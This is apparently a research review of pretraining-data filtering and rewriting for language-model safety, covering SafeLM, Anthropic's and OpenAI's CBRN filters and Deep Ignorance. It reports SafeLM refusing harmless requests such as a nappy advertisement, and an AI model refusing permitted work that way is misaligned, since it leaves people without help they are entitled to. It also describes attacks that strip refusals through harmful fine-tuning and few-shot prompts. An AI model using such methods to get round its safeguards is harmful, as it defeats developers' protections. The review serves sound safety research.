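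Related experiments from 2026 tested similar claims but did not repeat the 4chan experiment. The closest parallel at a larger scale is *Alignment Pretraining*, which used 6.9-billion-parameter models. For one model, extra synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly made up about 1% of the pretraining data. Before post-training, this model chose the misaligned action in 51% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model without the extra documents. After SFT and DPO, it chose the misaligned action less often than the other model. The researchers suggested the Harvard explanation as a possible reason, but they also found that some other ways of adding such documents caused lasting harm.

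Sam and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models and found that the one trained only on safe text was the least safe before post-training. The other models were also trained on harmful material that the researchers had rewritten with warnings or converted into refusals, and in some versions tagged as unsafe. Introducing this material earlier made it easier for a linear probe to separate safe text from harmful text. That fits the Harvard account of recognition, but the warnings and refusals alone could have made the models safer.

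In a small artificial experiment, rewriting harmful text led to more harmful answers than removing it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 135-million-parameter models on invented facts about drugs and their effects. The harmful text named a drug that would cause a given injury. When the researchers removed this text, fine-tuning on harmless data still led the model to answer 43.2% of harmful requests. The figure was 62% when they kept the text but rewrote it to describe the injury as dangerous.

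Other studies support removing or suppressing bad text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced bias in very small models. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) continued pretraining existing models on junk posts from Twitter/X and found that instruction tuning could not fully repair the damage to their reasoning. The posts were not chosen for toxicity, but the result suggests that post-training may not undo the harm from every kind of bad data.

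*IF-GUIDE* (2025) suppressed the influence of harmful tokens during training. This made models up to ten times less toxic than untreated ones, and up to three times less toxic than methods such as DPO did. The Harvard group's baseline was weak by comparison, since preference training barely affected their clean model. To choose between the two strategies, a developer would need to see both applied to the same model, with equally good post-training.

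It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond toxicity. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that in two models of about 7 billion parameters, the ability to steer a concept develops during training, and differently for different concepts. The Harvard group did not test whether adding a body of facts makes those facts easier to suppress, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the group's claim applies only to propensities. Even for propensities, bad examples may not be the best addition. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model given extra documents about AI systems behaving well chose the misaligned action 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the model without them.

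## Training only on text rated safe and the SafeLM models

While the Harvard group added abusive posts to pretraining data, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, pretrained a small model only on text that a classifier had rated completely safe. They then trained it to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on school mathematics. Before the mathematics fine-tuning, this model and one pretrained on unfiltered data seemed about equally safe. Afterwards, the model pretrained on safe text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the other. Rewriting the harmful text worked much better than deleting it, and they used rewriting in the models they released as SafeLM.

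### A safety score from 0 to 5

Maini and colleagues wrote a scoring guide and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, use it to rate a sample of web pages. Text suitable for everyone, including children, scores 0. Mild swearing scores 1, and a minor insult or a passing mention of political or religious beliefs scores 2. Stereotypes, moderate violence and brief references to weapons or self-harm score 3. Slurs, extremist beliefs and detailed advice that could cause harm score 4. Threats, hate speech and instructions for illegal acts score 5. A page gets the highest score that any part of it would get.

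A filter that keeps only pages scoring 0 therefore removes a lot of ordinary writing about politics, religion and crime. The score also doesn't distinguish toxicity from hazardous knowledge, since hate speech and instructions for an illegal act both score 5.

Maini and colleagues scored the whole corpus with a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small trained classifier, taking the higher of the two scores. This combination flagged 95% of the held-back test pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more, while a profanity checker of the kind developers had used on earlier corpora flagged 3%. The researchers deliberately favoured recall over precision, and some of the models they tried along the way were very prone to false alarms. One gave a page of Christmas worksheets for young children a score of 3 for "illegal activity".

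All of the pretrained models had 1.7 billion parameters and used the design of SmolLM2, an open model family. The model card for locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, one of the released versions, lists 600 billion training tokens, over twenty times what the Harvard group used. Much of the text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. That selection had already removed much of the worst material, so the "raw" data in these experiments was fairly clean. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effects of filtering unselected web text.

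### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues also tried to use the pages that their filter rejected. They had a language model rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 as lessons for schoolchildren, in formats such as a textbook chapter, a podcast script or a conversation between a parent and child. The rewrites were meant to keep the facts and explain why the subject was sensitive.

The researchers turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and gives a reason. They then had a model turn such dialogues into articles about the ethical reasons for refusing, which they called moral education. They included both kinds of text in the pretraining corpus, so the SafeLM models were trained on refusals before post-training began.

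### How school mathematics weakened the refusals

Maini and colleagues measured safety at three stages. Straight after pretraining, they gave the models the openings of harmful texts to complete. The standard model produced harmful completions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model with the full set of changes. These rates depend heavily on the details of the test and training. Li and colleagues, who tested SafeLM a year later in *Beyond Safe Data*, used the same prompts and found harmful completions only 9.89% of the time in their own standard model.

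Maini and colleagues then post-trained the models on ordinary conversations and safety examples, with refusals making up about a tenth of the data. The differences between the models almost disappeared. The researchers describe all attack success rates at this stage as near zero, and a developer who stopped testing here would have concluded that the pretraining data hardly mattered.

The third stage was fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The set contains nothing harmful or related to safety, yet the standard model's attack success rate nearly quadrupled, to 38.8% across four collections of harmful requests. The rate for the model with the full set of changes rose only slightly.

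This is direct evidence that refusal training can wear off even when no one is attacking the model. Testing the model's arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

It is less certain why mathematics has this effect. Sam and colleagues, who include several of the SafeLM researchers, cite evidence that safety training often changes only the first few tokens of a response. A refusal usually begins with an apology or "I can't", while a worked solution begins directly with the problem. Training on thousands of worked solutions therefore repeatedly reinforces starting to answer whatever is asked, which could be enough to displace the refusal. Maini and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the wrapper account of post-training.

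### The effect of each change to the data

The researchers then pretrained models on different versions of the corpus and gave each model the same post-training and mathematics. From the third row on, each row of the table adds something to the data in the row above.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
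| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral-education articles | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues say the rise in the second row occurs because a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Longpre and colleagues and the Harvard group had the same idea about toxicity, and Maini and colleagues apply it to refusals. But a gap of five percentage points is not large, and repeating the pretraining with another random seed might have widened or removed it.

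The follow-up by Sam and colleagues did not include a model trained on unfiltered data, so it did not test the comparison between the first two rows of the table. It does support the lower half of the table, because the safe-only model did worse than models also trained on the rewritten text and refusals.

The later rows are more convincing, since together they more than halve the rate, but they are harder to interpret because none of the models in the table combined unfiltered web text with refusal dialogues and moral education. These additions might have worked just as well, or better, if the harmful pages had stayed in the corpus. The filter's contribution to the 20.0% figure is therefore unknown, and in the only row that isolates the filter, it made the result slightly worse.

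Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten text, although Maini and colleagues describe its gain as the largest. The rate was lowest after moral education only because it was added last.

The safe-only model averaged 42.7% on nine standard tests of general ability, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 42.8%. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text risks a serious loss of factual knowledge, but these results don't show one. The tests probably would not have detected a loss confined to a specialised subject, because even the unfiltered model scored just 27.4% on MMLU, barely better than guessing.

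Sam and colleagues also varied when the rewritten text and refusals entered the corpus. Adding them after the first 20% of training, which used only safe text, gave the lowest attack success rate after the mathematics training, at least when the model generated text in the usual way. So a period of safe-only training may do no harm if harmful subjects are introduced later. They suggest that a model may learn safety lessons better once it has learned basic language, but they did not test this. The models given the safety text earlier also trained on more of it in total, although more of it did not consistently make them safer.

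### Harmfulness tags

The lowest figure, 8.4%, required one more change to the data and a different way of generating text. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a special warning token at random places in harmful text, up to 5% of the length of each passage, but never in safe text. The model learned to predict this token like any other, so it assigned the token a higher probability when the surrounding text was harmful.

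A method called SafeBeam uses that probability while the model generates text. It keeps several candidate continuations and checks the probability the model assigns to the tag coming next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities, then keeps the most fluent of the rest and extends them by another token.

Adding the tag only during post-training was much less effective. The attack success rate after training on mathematics was then about 30%, nearly four times as high as when the tag was used from the start of pretraining. Both models learned the same kind of warning but at different stages, so the difference suggests that the effects of safety training last longer when it begins in pretraining, whatever the effect of filtering.

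SafeBeam ranks candidate continuations only against each other, so half of them survive even if they all comply with a harmful request. It can steer the model towards a refusal only if the candidates include a refusal or something close to one. Like the Harvard group's activation steering, it also protects only a model that the developer runs. The drop from 38.8% to 8.4% in the abstract of *Safety Pretraining* combines a change in the model with a change in how it is run, so the 20.0% figure is more relevant for an open-weight model.

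The tags seemed to help the model recognise harmful text. In the probe results from Sam and colleagues, early exposure helped most when the text was tagged. This is not very surprising, because the tags come from nearly the same scores that the probe was meant to predict. A better test would have used harmful text that someone else had labelled.

### The re-test with deliberate attacks

Training on mathematics problems is a milder test of a safeguard than training meant to break it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to break the safeguard in two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, one standard and one pretrained on filtered data. They fine-tuned both on five passes through a set of 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also tried attacks that don't change the weights, including few-shot prompts, which contain several harmful requests with compliant answers followed by a new harmful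 request.

The filtered model, with and without extra post-training defences, was on average only slightly more resistant to the fine-tuning, and it was substantially more vulnerable to the few-shot prompts. Filtering gave much less protection here than when the same researchers removed biology papers from a larger model's data. They suspect that the protection depends on whether the unwanted behaviour needs precise knowledge.

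Many of the harmful requests in these tests do not require hazardous scientific knowledge. The examples that Maini and colleagues print include requests for a campaign to ridicule overweight people and a defamatory article about a US president. Any model that can write fluent English can attempt these, however clean its training data, and only a tendency to refuse would stop it.

O'Brien and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge both whether the model refused and how correct and specific its answer was, so an eager but useless answer would get a low score. The filtered model's small advantage after fine-tuning could therefore mean that it was slightly less willing to comply, or that it was just as willing but slightly less competent. The few-shot result is more informative because a loss of competence should have lowered the filtered model's score, but the score rose. The examples in the prompt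 may have supplied some of what the model had missed in pretraining, but nobody has tested this.

Circuit breaking worked well on both models, but training them to give plausible wrong answers to harmful requests did not. O'Brien and colleagues caution that results from models this small may not carry over to large ones.

*Beyond Safe Data* reports a harsher test, this time of SafeLM, which was also trained on rewritten text and refusals. Li and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM and a model with standard pretraining on 330 harmful instructions with compliant answers. They mixed in 30 examples from each model's own post-training to help preserve its refusals. Both models then complied with more than 75% of a different set of harmful requests. With SafeBeam switched on, SafeLM still complied with more than 60%.

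Their grader was more lenient towards the attacker than the others, counting any sign of willingness to comply, however vague. Maini and colleagues had required a clear and substantial instance of the harmful behaviour, so the percentages from the different papers can't be compared directly. But SafeLM and the standard model were graded the same way here, and SafeLM's pretraining gave it no obvious advantage. Its refusals seem to hold up far better after training on mathematics than under attack.

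### Why safe data may not be enough

Li and colleagues argue that no amount of cleaning would have fixed this, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. Their evidence is the experiment with invented drugs described earlier, in which the model could still answer many harmful requests after the harmful text was removed. It had learned the drugs' side effects, and could apparently use that knowledge to work out which drug would cause a particular harm.

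When they removed the side effects as well, the model answered almost no harmful requests, but its accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Part of that drop was inevitable, because some of the permitted questions were about side effects, which this model had never been trained on. Real pharmacology presents the same choice, since a doctor needs to know which drugs are dangerous together, and that information is enough for someone who wants to hurt a patient. To remove a dangerous ability completely, a filter must also remove the facts from which a model could reconstruct it.

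As an alternative, Li and colleagues kept the text and inserted a short label after every hundred words or so, marking the preceding passage as safe or unsafe. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this labelled text and labelled its post-training data in the same way. The model then labelled its own answers and stopped when it labelled one unsafe.

This made the model better at recognizing unsafe responses. It caught 91.22% of them, compared with 80.35% for a model trained on the verdicts only in post-training, though it also raised a few more false alarms. It was also harder to corrupt by fine-tuning on harmful examples. It complied with 7% of harmful requests afterward, while the model that had learned the habit only in post-training lost it quickly. As with SafeLM's tags, the effects of earlier training lasted longer.

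However, the 7% figure depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Li and colleagues had again mixed in 30 post-training examples and changed the prompt format so that each answer had to begin with a verdict. Without those two measures, the rate was 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning and 20.75% after fine-tuning on school mathematics. For an open-weight model, those rates are hardly better than SafeLM's.

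### Does SafeLM refuse too much?

Maini and colleagues also tested their models on 300 harmless requests from PHTest, a collection of requests designed to sound harmful or controversial. GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as helpful, irrelevant or a refusal. The safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the standard one.

Li and colleagues reached a very different conclusion and describe "severe overrefusal". In their test, SafeLM responded helpfully to 88.66% of 300 everyday requests from Alpaca, a general-purpose set, compared with 93.67% for their standard model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about format, SafeLM scored 13.12% and the standard model 27.36%. SafeLM also refused some plainly harmless requests. It refused to write an advertisement for nappies, and it refused to write a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, without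 commas, on the grounds that the style was not culturally appropriate.

"Severe" seems too strong for the Alpaca result, where the gap is about 15 requests out of 300. When a judge compared each model's answers with reference answers, SafeLM's also won more often, 38% of the time compared with 23.33% for the standard model's. The IFEval gap is more serious, but a model can fail that test by either refusing an instruction or ignoring it, and the score doesn't show how often each happened.

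The two papers also compared different things. Maini and colleagues gave their models nearly identical post-training, so any difference between them should come from pretraining. Li and colleagues compared the released SafeLM with their own model, which had different post-training data and a sixth as much pretraining. They showed that SafeLM refuses some harmless requests, but its post-training could be the cause. *Safety Pretraining* tested only requests that sounded dangerous, so its tests would not have included a request for a travel itinerary.

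Sam and colleagues come closest to filling the gap, because they used Alpaca requests and kept the post-training constant. With ordinary text generation, models shown the rewritten text and refusals from early in pretraining complied with harmless requests slightly more often than the model trained only on safe text. With SafeBeam, early exposure made the models refuse slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more often helpful.

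## Removing weapons-related text at Anthropic and OpenAI

The SafeLM filter gave hate speech and instructions for illegal acts the same score. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published results on narrower filtering, aimed at text that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic measured a small loss of hazardous knowledge and no clear loss of useful knowledge. OpenAI halved some of its biology data and saw no sign that this reduced the model's biology knowledge. Neither company fine-tuned a filtered model alongside an otherwise identical unfiltered one, so their results provide little evidence about tamper resistance.

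### How Anthropic chose a classifier

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding CBRN text. The method that took the least compute searched each document for names on a watch list and measured how densely they occurred. Another was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. A third compared how well an ordinary language model and one specialised in harmful CBRN text predicted each document. If the specialised model did much better, the document was probably harmful.

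In the remaining methods, a language model judged each document. In one, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, a set of written rules (a "constitution") and asked it to flag documents that broke them. In another, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of Sonnet that does not refuse wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, which includes WMDP-Bio. Sonnet with the written rules got the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model got 0.94.

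Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so the researchers used the small classifier alone, with the watch list, or with Sonnet as a second step. Adding the watch list made no consistent difference. Adding Sonnet made the filter ineffective, and models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones, and that labelled examples convey what counts as harmful better than written rules do. If Sonnet was used to confirm what the small classifier had flagged, the two-step filter would also have removed less text. A high F1 score on generated documents did not predict which filter would work.

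The researchers chose to use only the small classifier. They read samples of the text it flagged and found that the samples contained the kind of information they wanted to remove. This checked the classifier's precision but gave no information about the hazardous documents it missed.

### From 33.7% to 30.8%

Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Longpre's group had not done this.

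On WMDP, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33%, a figure they get by first subtracting the 25% that a model would score by guessing. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered one 5.8 points above it, so the filtered model kept

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

of the original margin and lost the other third. Without the correction, the reduction is 2.9/33.7, or just under 9%.

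The correction is reasonable because answers that a model gets right by luck are not a concern. By the formula given earlier for separating knowledge from guesses, the share of questions that the model answered from knowledge fell from 11.6% to 7.7%. On a test of 1,000 questions, that would be about 39 fewer answers from knowledge. Guessing would recover about ten of them, leaving 29 fewer correct answers.

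But the percentage is large mainly because the starting margin was small. The same 2.9-point fall would be a 4.5% reduction for a model that began at 90%, and a 100% reduction for one that began at 27.9%. The estimate is also imprecise, because each accuracy has an uncertainty of ±0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true relative reduction could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The researchers also chose this filtering threshold after trying several, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

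The figure doesn't show that filtering cuts risk by a third. The unfiltered model answered so few questions correctly that it would have been little use to anyone, and its results don't show how the same filter would affect a model that can answer most of them. Risk also need not fall in proportion to knowledge, because lacking one essential fact may make someone fail completely, or make no difference if they can look it up. The filter may also work better on WMDP than on hazardous knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover, because the researchers used WMDP questions to generate the harmful documents for comparing classifiers.

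The researchers measured useful abilities with tests of prose, computer code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and its chemistry and biology questions. None of these showed a significant drop at the chosen threshold. The mathematics results were noisy, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others. Overly aggressive filtering reduced performance most in chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that a filter can reduce hazardous knowledge without obviously weakening the model in other areas. It answers neither of the two main questions about filtering, because they did not test fine-tuning, refusals, or whether the filtered models could still recognise a hazardous request. They list fine-tuning as future work, along with how much knowledge an attacker could restore by putting it in the prompt.

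### OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss

OpenAI had been filtering CBRN text for longer. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it used its moderation tools and safety classifiers to remove such text from GPT-4o's training data, along with hateful and violent content. OpenAI regarded this filtering as an extra layer of defence. It thought most effective safety work came after pretraining, because filtering alone could not deal with harms that depend on context.

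The filter became more important in August 2025, when OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters, focusing on hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and then trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

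Wallace's team at OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They acted as this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser.

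The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. The fine-tuned model still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same. Another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

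To see whether halving gpt-oss's biology data had an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. The two models were about equally good at general reasoning, so the researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology. After they removed the refusals from both models, o4-mini was no better, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

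This comparison cannot isolate the effect of filtering, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than filtering. Some of the tests have confidence intervals several points wide, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect as small as Anthropic's 2.9 points. It also reflects the halving of biology data more than the removal of hazardous documents. Halving the data is a weak way to keep a model from learning a fact. If the fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of being removed, the chance that all ten are removed is about one in a thousand. On some tests, such as the long-form questions about biological threats, OpenAI's models could also search the web, which may have hidden gaps in their knowledge.

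In their attack, Wallace and colleagues also did not retrain the model on the removed documents, which is the most obvious way to undo a filter. They acknowledge that doing so might have made the model more capable. They also point out that an attacker may gain little from adding biology data if halving that data made so little difference. Both could be true of different material, since the model may have kept its general biology and lost a few rarer facts that matter more.

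The gpt-oss models show at least that a developer can filter hazardous text and still teach a model to refuse. Before the attack, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on the long-form threat questions because it declined to answer them. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the filter made refusal training easier or harder.

### What other developers disclose

Companies rarely publish enough about their filters for outsiders to judge those filters. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, said the large developers were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributed this to competition and worries about copyright (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*).

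Reports on newer models often mention filtering without giving its separate effect. Meta describes protections for its Muse Spark model that start with filtering the training data and continue through safety training. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assesses all the safeguards together and concludes that the remaining chemical and biological risk was acceptable when the company ran the model within its Meta AI service.

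The developers of Beam, who had not yet built filters for individual harms, compared 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. A model had to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, so it could not score well by guessing. Every model scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. Beam scored highest, but gpt-oss-120b was still well above the experts, so OpenAI's filter did not leave it ignorant of the subject.

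The *Beam Model Technical Report* also shows that Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests and gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%, while ten of the other eleven models refused 35.9% or fewer. Beam and gpt-oss-120b both answered at least 97% of harmless biology questions. So gpt-oss-120b was better than most of the models at distinguishing the two kinds of request, despite its filtered data. Beam did about as well without a biology filter, which suggests that safety training matters more than filtering for making this distinction.

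The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a measurement in October 2026, though for hacking rather than biology. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in The Indian Express, reports that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded at most of the tasks and outperformed its predecessor.

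The two versions differed in more than their pretraining filtering. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, considers the effect weak and worries that companies are treating data filtering as a robust solution when it is not (O'Brien, 2026).

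### Can a filter spare legitimate science?

Chen and colleagues say it is an open question how precisely a filter can separate hazardous knowledge from the useful science it overlaps with. Their results suggest this is difficult, since stricter filtering weakened the model's ordinary chemistry and biology before anything else.

In 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff who works on misuse explained publicly why the company had decided that filtering was not the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about weapons had made relatively little difference to what the models could do. Removing more had given mixed results, and making a model truly unhelpful for weapons work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that scientists would have little use for the model. Anthropic preferred to screen conversations with classifiers, which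 it can update when someone finds a way past them.

A researcher who had worked on filtering replied that this left out most of the information needed to judge it, such as whether the company had used a crude word list or a careful series of classifiers, and whether it had tested textbook questions or practical tasks. What replaces the removed documents also matters, because extra text on harmless biology can make up for much of the damage. The researcher pointed to the larger public experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, in which filtering brought scores on hazardous biology close to chance without a notable loss of general biology knowledge.

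The two sides are partly talking about different levels of science. MMLU covers roughly what a student learns at college, and a model can keep all of that while losing knowledge that a working virologist needs. The defenders of filtering accept this and propose giving most people the filtered model and registered scientists a copy trained further on the removed material. That would limit the harm to science, but only if the developer can control who gets the second version.

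A harder objection is that a capable model may work out what the filter removed, as a very small one did in the invented-drug experiment. People first discovered these facts from more general knowledge, and a model that is good at science might do the same. How often this happens with real biology in a large model has to be tested, and the gpt-oss comparison is too loose to settle it.

Anthropic's staff member also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with search tools. If a company can monitor its model closely enough to stop it from finding and using dangerous material, filtering adds less. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played down this problem, arguing that anyone with a search tool could find the material without a model's help. O'Brien now thinks that was a mistake, because AI agents can do much more with what they find than the chatbots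 of 2025 could.

O'Brien does not think filtering is enough by itself, even for open-weight models, where the case for it is strongest, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt.

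## Removing biothreat papers from a 6.9-billion-parameter model in Deep Ignorance

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, one on ordinary data and the others on data with most text about biological threats removed. They then fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered models in the same way on about 300 million tokens of biothreat text, a comparison neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had made. The filtered models learned some of the material but still knew less than the unfiltered one at the end. Circuit breaking, the post-training method they used for comparison, failed early in the same fine-tuning attack, and also failed when the new training text had nothing to do with biology. None of these models had been trained to refuse requests, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about refusals.

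### How the filter worked

The filter targeted the subjects covered by the WMDP-Bio test. The test's makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on those subjects and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers on the target subjects and then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were also common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flagged any document with at least two of these terms as suspect.

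In the two-step version of the filter, a classifier then reviews the suspect documents. The researchers built it from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, and trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of their expert labels were for journal articles, but the same facts can appear on the web in a lecture or an exam, so they had a model rewrite papers in those forms and added web documents that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads long documents in chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The researchers set this threshold very low because they preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text.

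The two main filtered models were trained on data filtered mostly by the keyword list alone. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, the list removed 8.42% of the documents for both models, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million. The filters differed only for the final 50 billion tokens, when the "strong" filter still used just the keyword list and removed 9.36% of documents, while the "weak" filter added the classifier and removed 4.96%.

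In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the target text, but its precision was only 44%. By those figures, it also flagged about two-thirds of the harmless documents in the test, many of which were other scientific papers. The researchers did not measure precision on the real corpus, where it is presumably lower because target documents are much rarer. Even the weak filter removed unrelated documents. A small random sample of what it removed from the final stage included a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting source code.

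Filtering required little computation compared with training. Running both filtering steps on all the data would take 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model, and the weak filter took 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% was for generating examples for the classifier, which a developer would need to do only once. The percentage should be lower for larger models trained on the same corpus, because they take more computation to train but the filtering stays the same.

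### Training the models

The first 500 billion tokens came from DCLM, a collection of English web pages. The last 50 billion came from a mixture used in a stage called annealing or mid-training. Half of that mixture was more web text, 23% was scientific papers, and most of the rest was Wikipedia and examples of questions and instructions with answers. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would have enough knowledge of biology for a filter to make a visible difference.

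Deep Ignorance trained every model on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated a little of their data to reach that total, so less training cannot explain their lower biology scores. For the weak filter, Deep Ignorance also replaced the documents removed from the final training stage with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the data roughly constant.

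Each run took about five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. Because of that budget, the researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, which left the models weak for their size. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size, scored 67% on the same questions, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72%.

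### Why WMDP-Bio needed cleaning

A model that always chose the longest answer on WMDP-Bio would score 46%, well above chance. To test how much such clues could help, O'Brien and colleagues gave three capable open-weight models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%.

All three models picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions in this way. If they had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been right on about 20 questions, or one in 64. The researchers therefore set the 405 questions aside and used the remaining 868 as a cleaned test.

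| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

Cleaning the test lowered every score and made the weak filter look more effective. The weakly filtered model kept 58% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on the full test, but only 49% on the cleaned test.

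Filtering also lowered the models' scores on the guessable questions by 17 to 24 points, so guessing well seems to require some knowledge of biology. For example, only one of the four options may be a true statement, and a model trained on the relevant biology could pick it without seeing the question. The researchers therefore probably removed some real tests of knowledge along with the questions that gave away their answers, and the cleaned test may be harder than the original as well as fairer.

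The researchers used a second format to deal with the same problem. They gave the model each question without the options, calculated the probability it assigned to each of the four answers, corrected for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions. The rest make no sense without the options, because they include answers such as "both A and B" that refer to the others.

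### What the filtered models knew

In the main comparison on the cleaned test, the unfiltered model scored 43.55% and the weakly filtered model 33.87%. By the formula given earlier for separating knowledge from guesses, the share of questions answered from knowledge fell from about 25% to about 12%. The weak filter left just under half of the margin above chance, compared with two-thirds of a much smaller margin for Anthropic's filter.

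With the options hidden, the unfiltered model scored 36.34%, while both filtered models scored close enough to 25% to be indistinguishable from guessing. The blog post about the paper describes the filtered models as near random chance. That is accurate for this format but overstates the effect of filtering on multiple choice, where 33.87% on 868 questions is too high to be luck. The filtered models may have kept some relevant knowledge that helps only when they can compare the options, or they may just be good at eliminating bad ones.

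A model might also do badly because it has seen few multiple-choice questions about science in training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training both models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both improved by about two points on the cleaned test, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

Deep Ignorance also tested all four combinations of filters across the two stages of training. The general average in the table covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

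| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in final stage | Cleaned multiple choice | Options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
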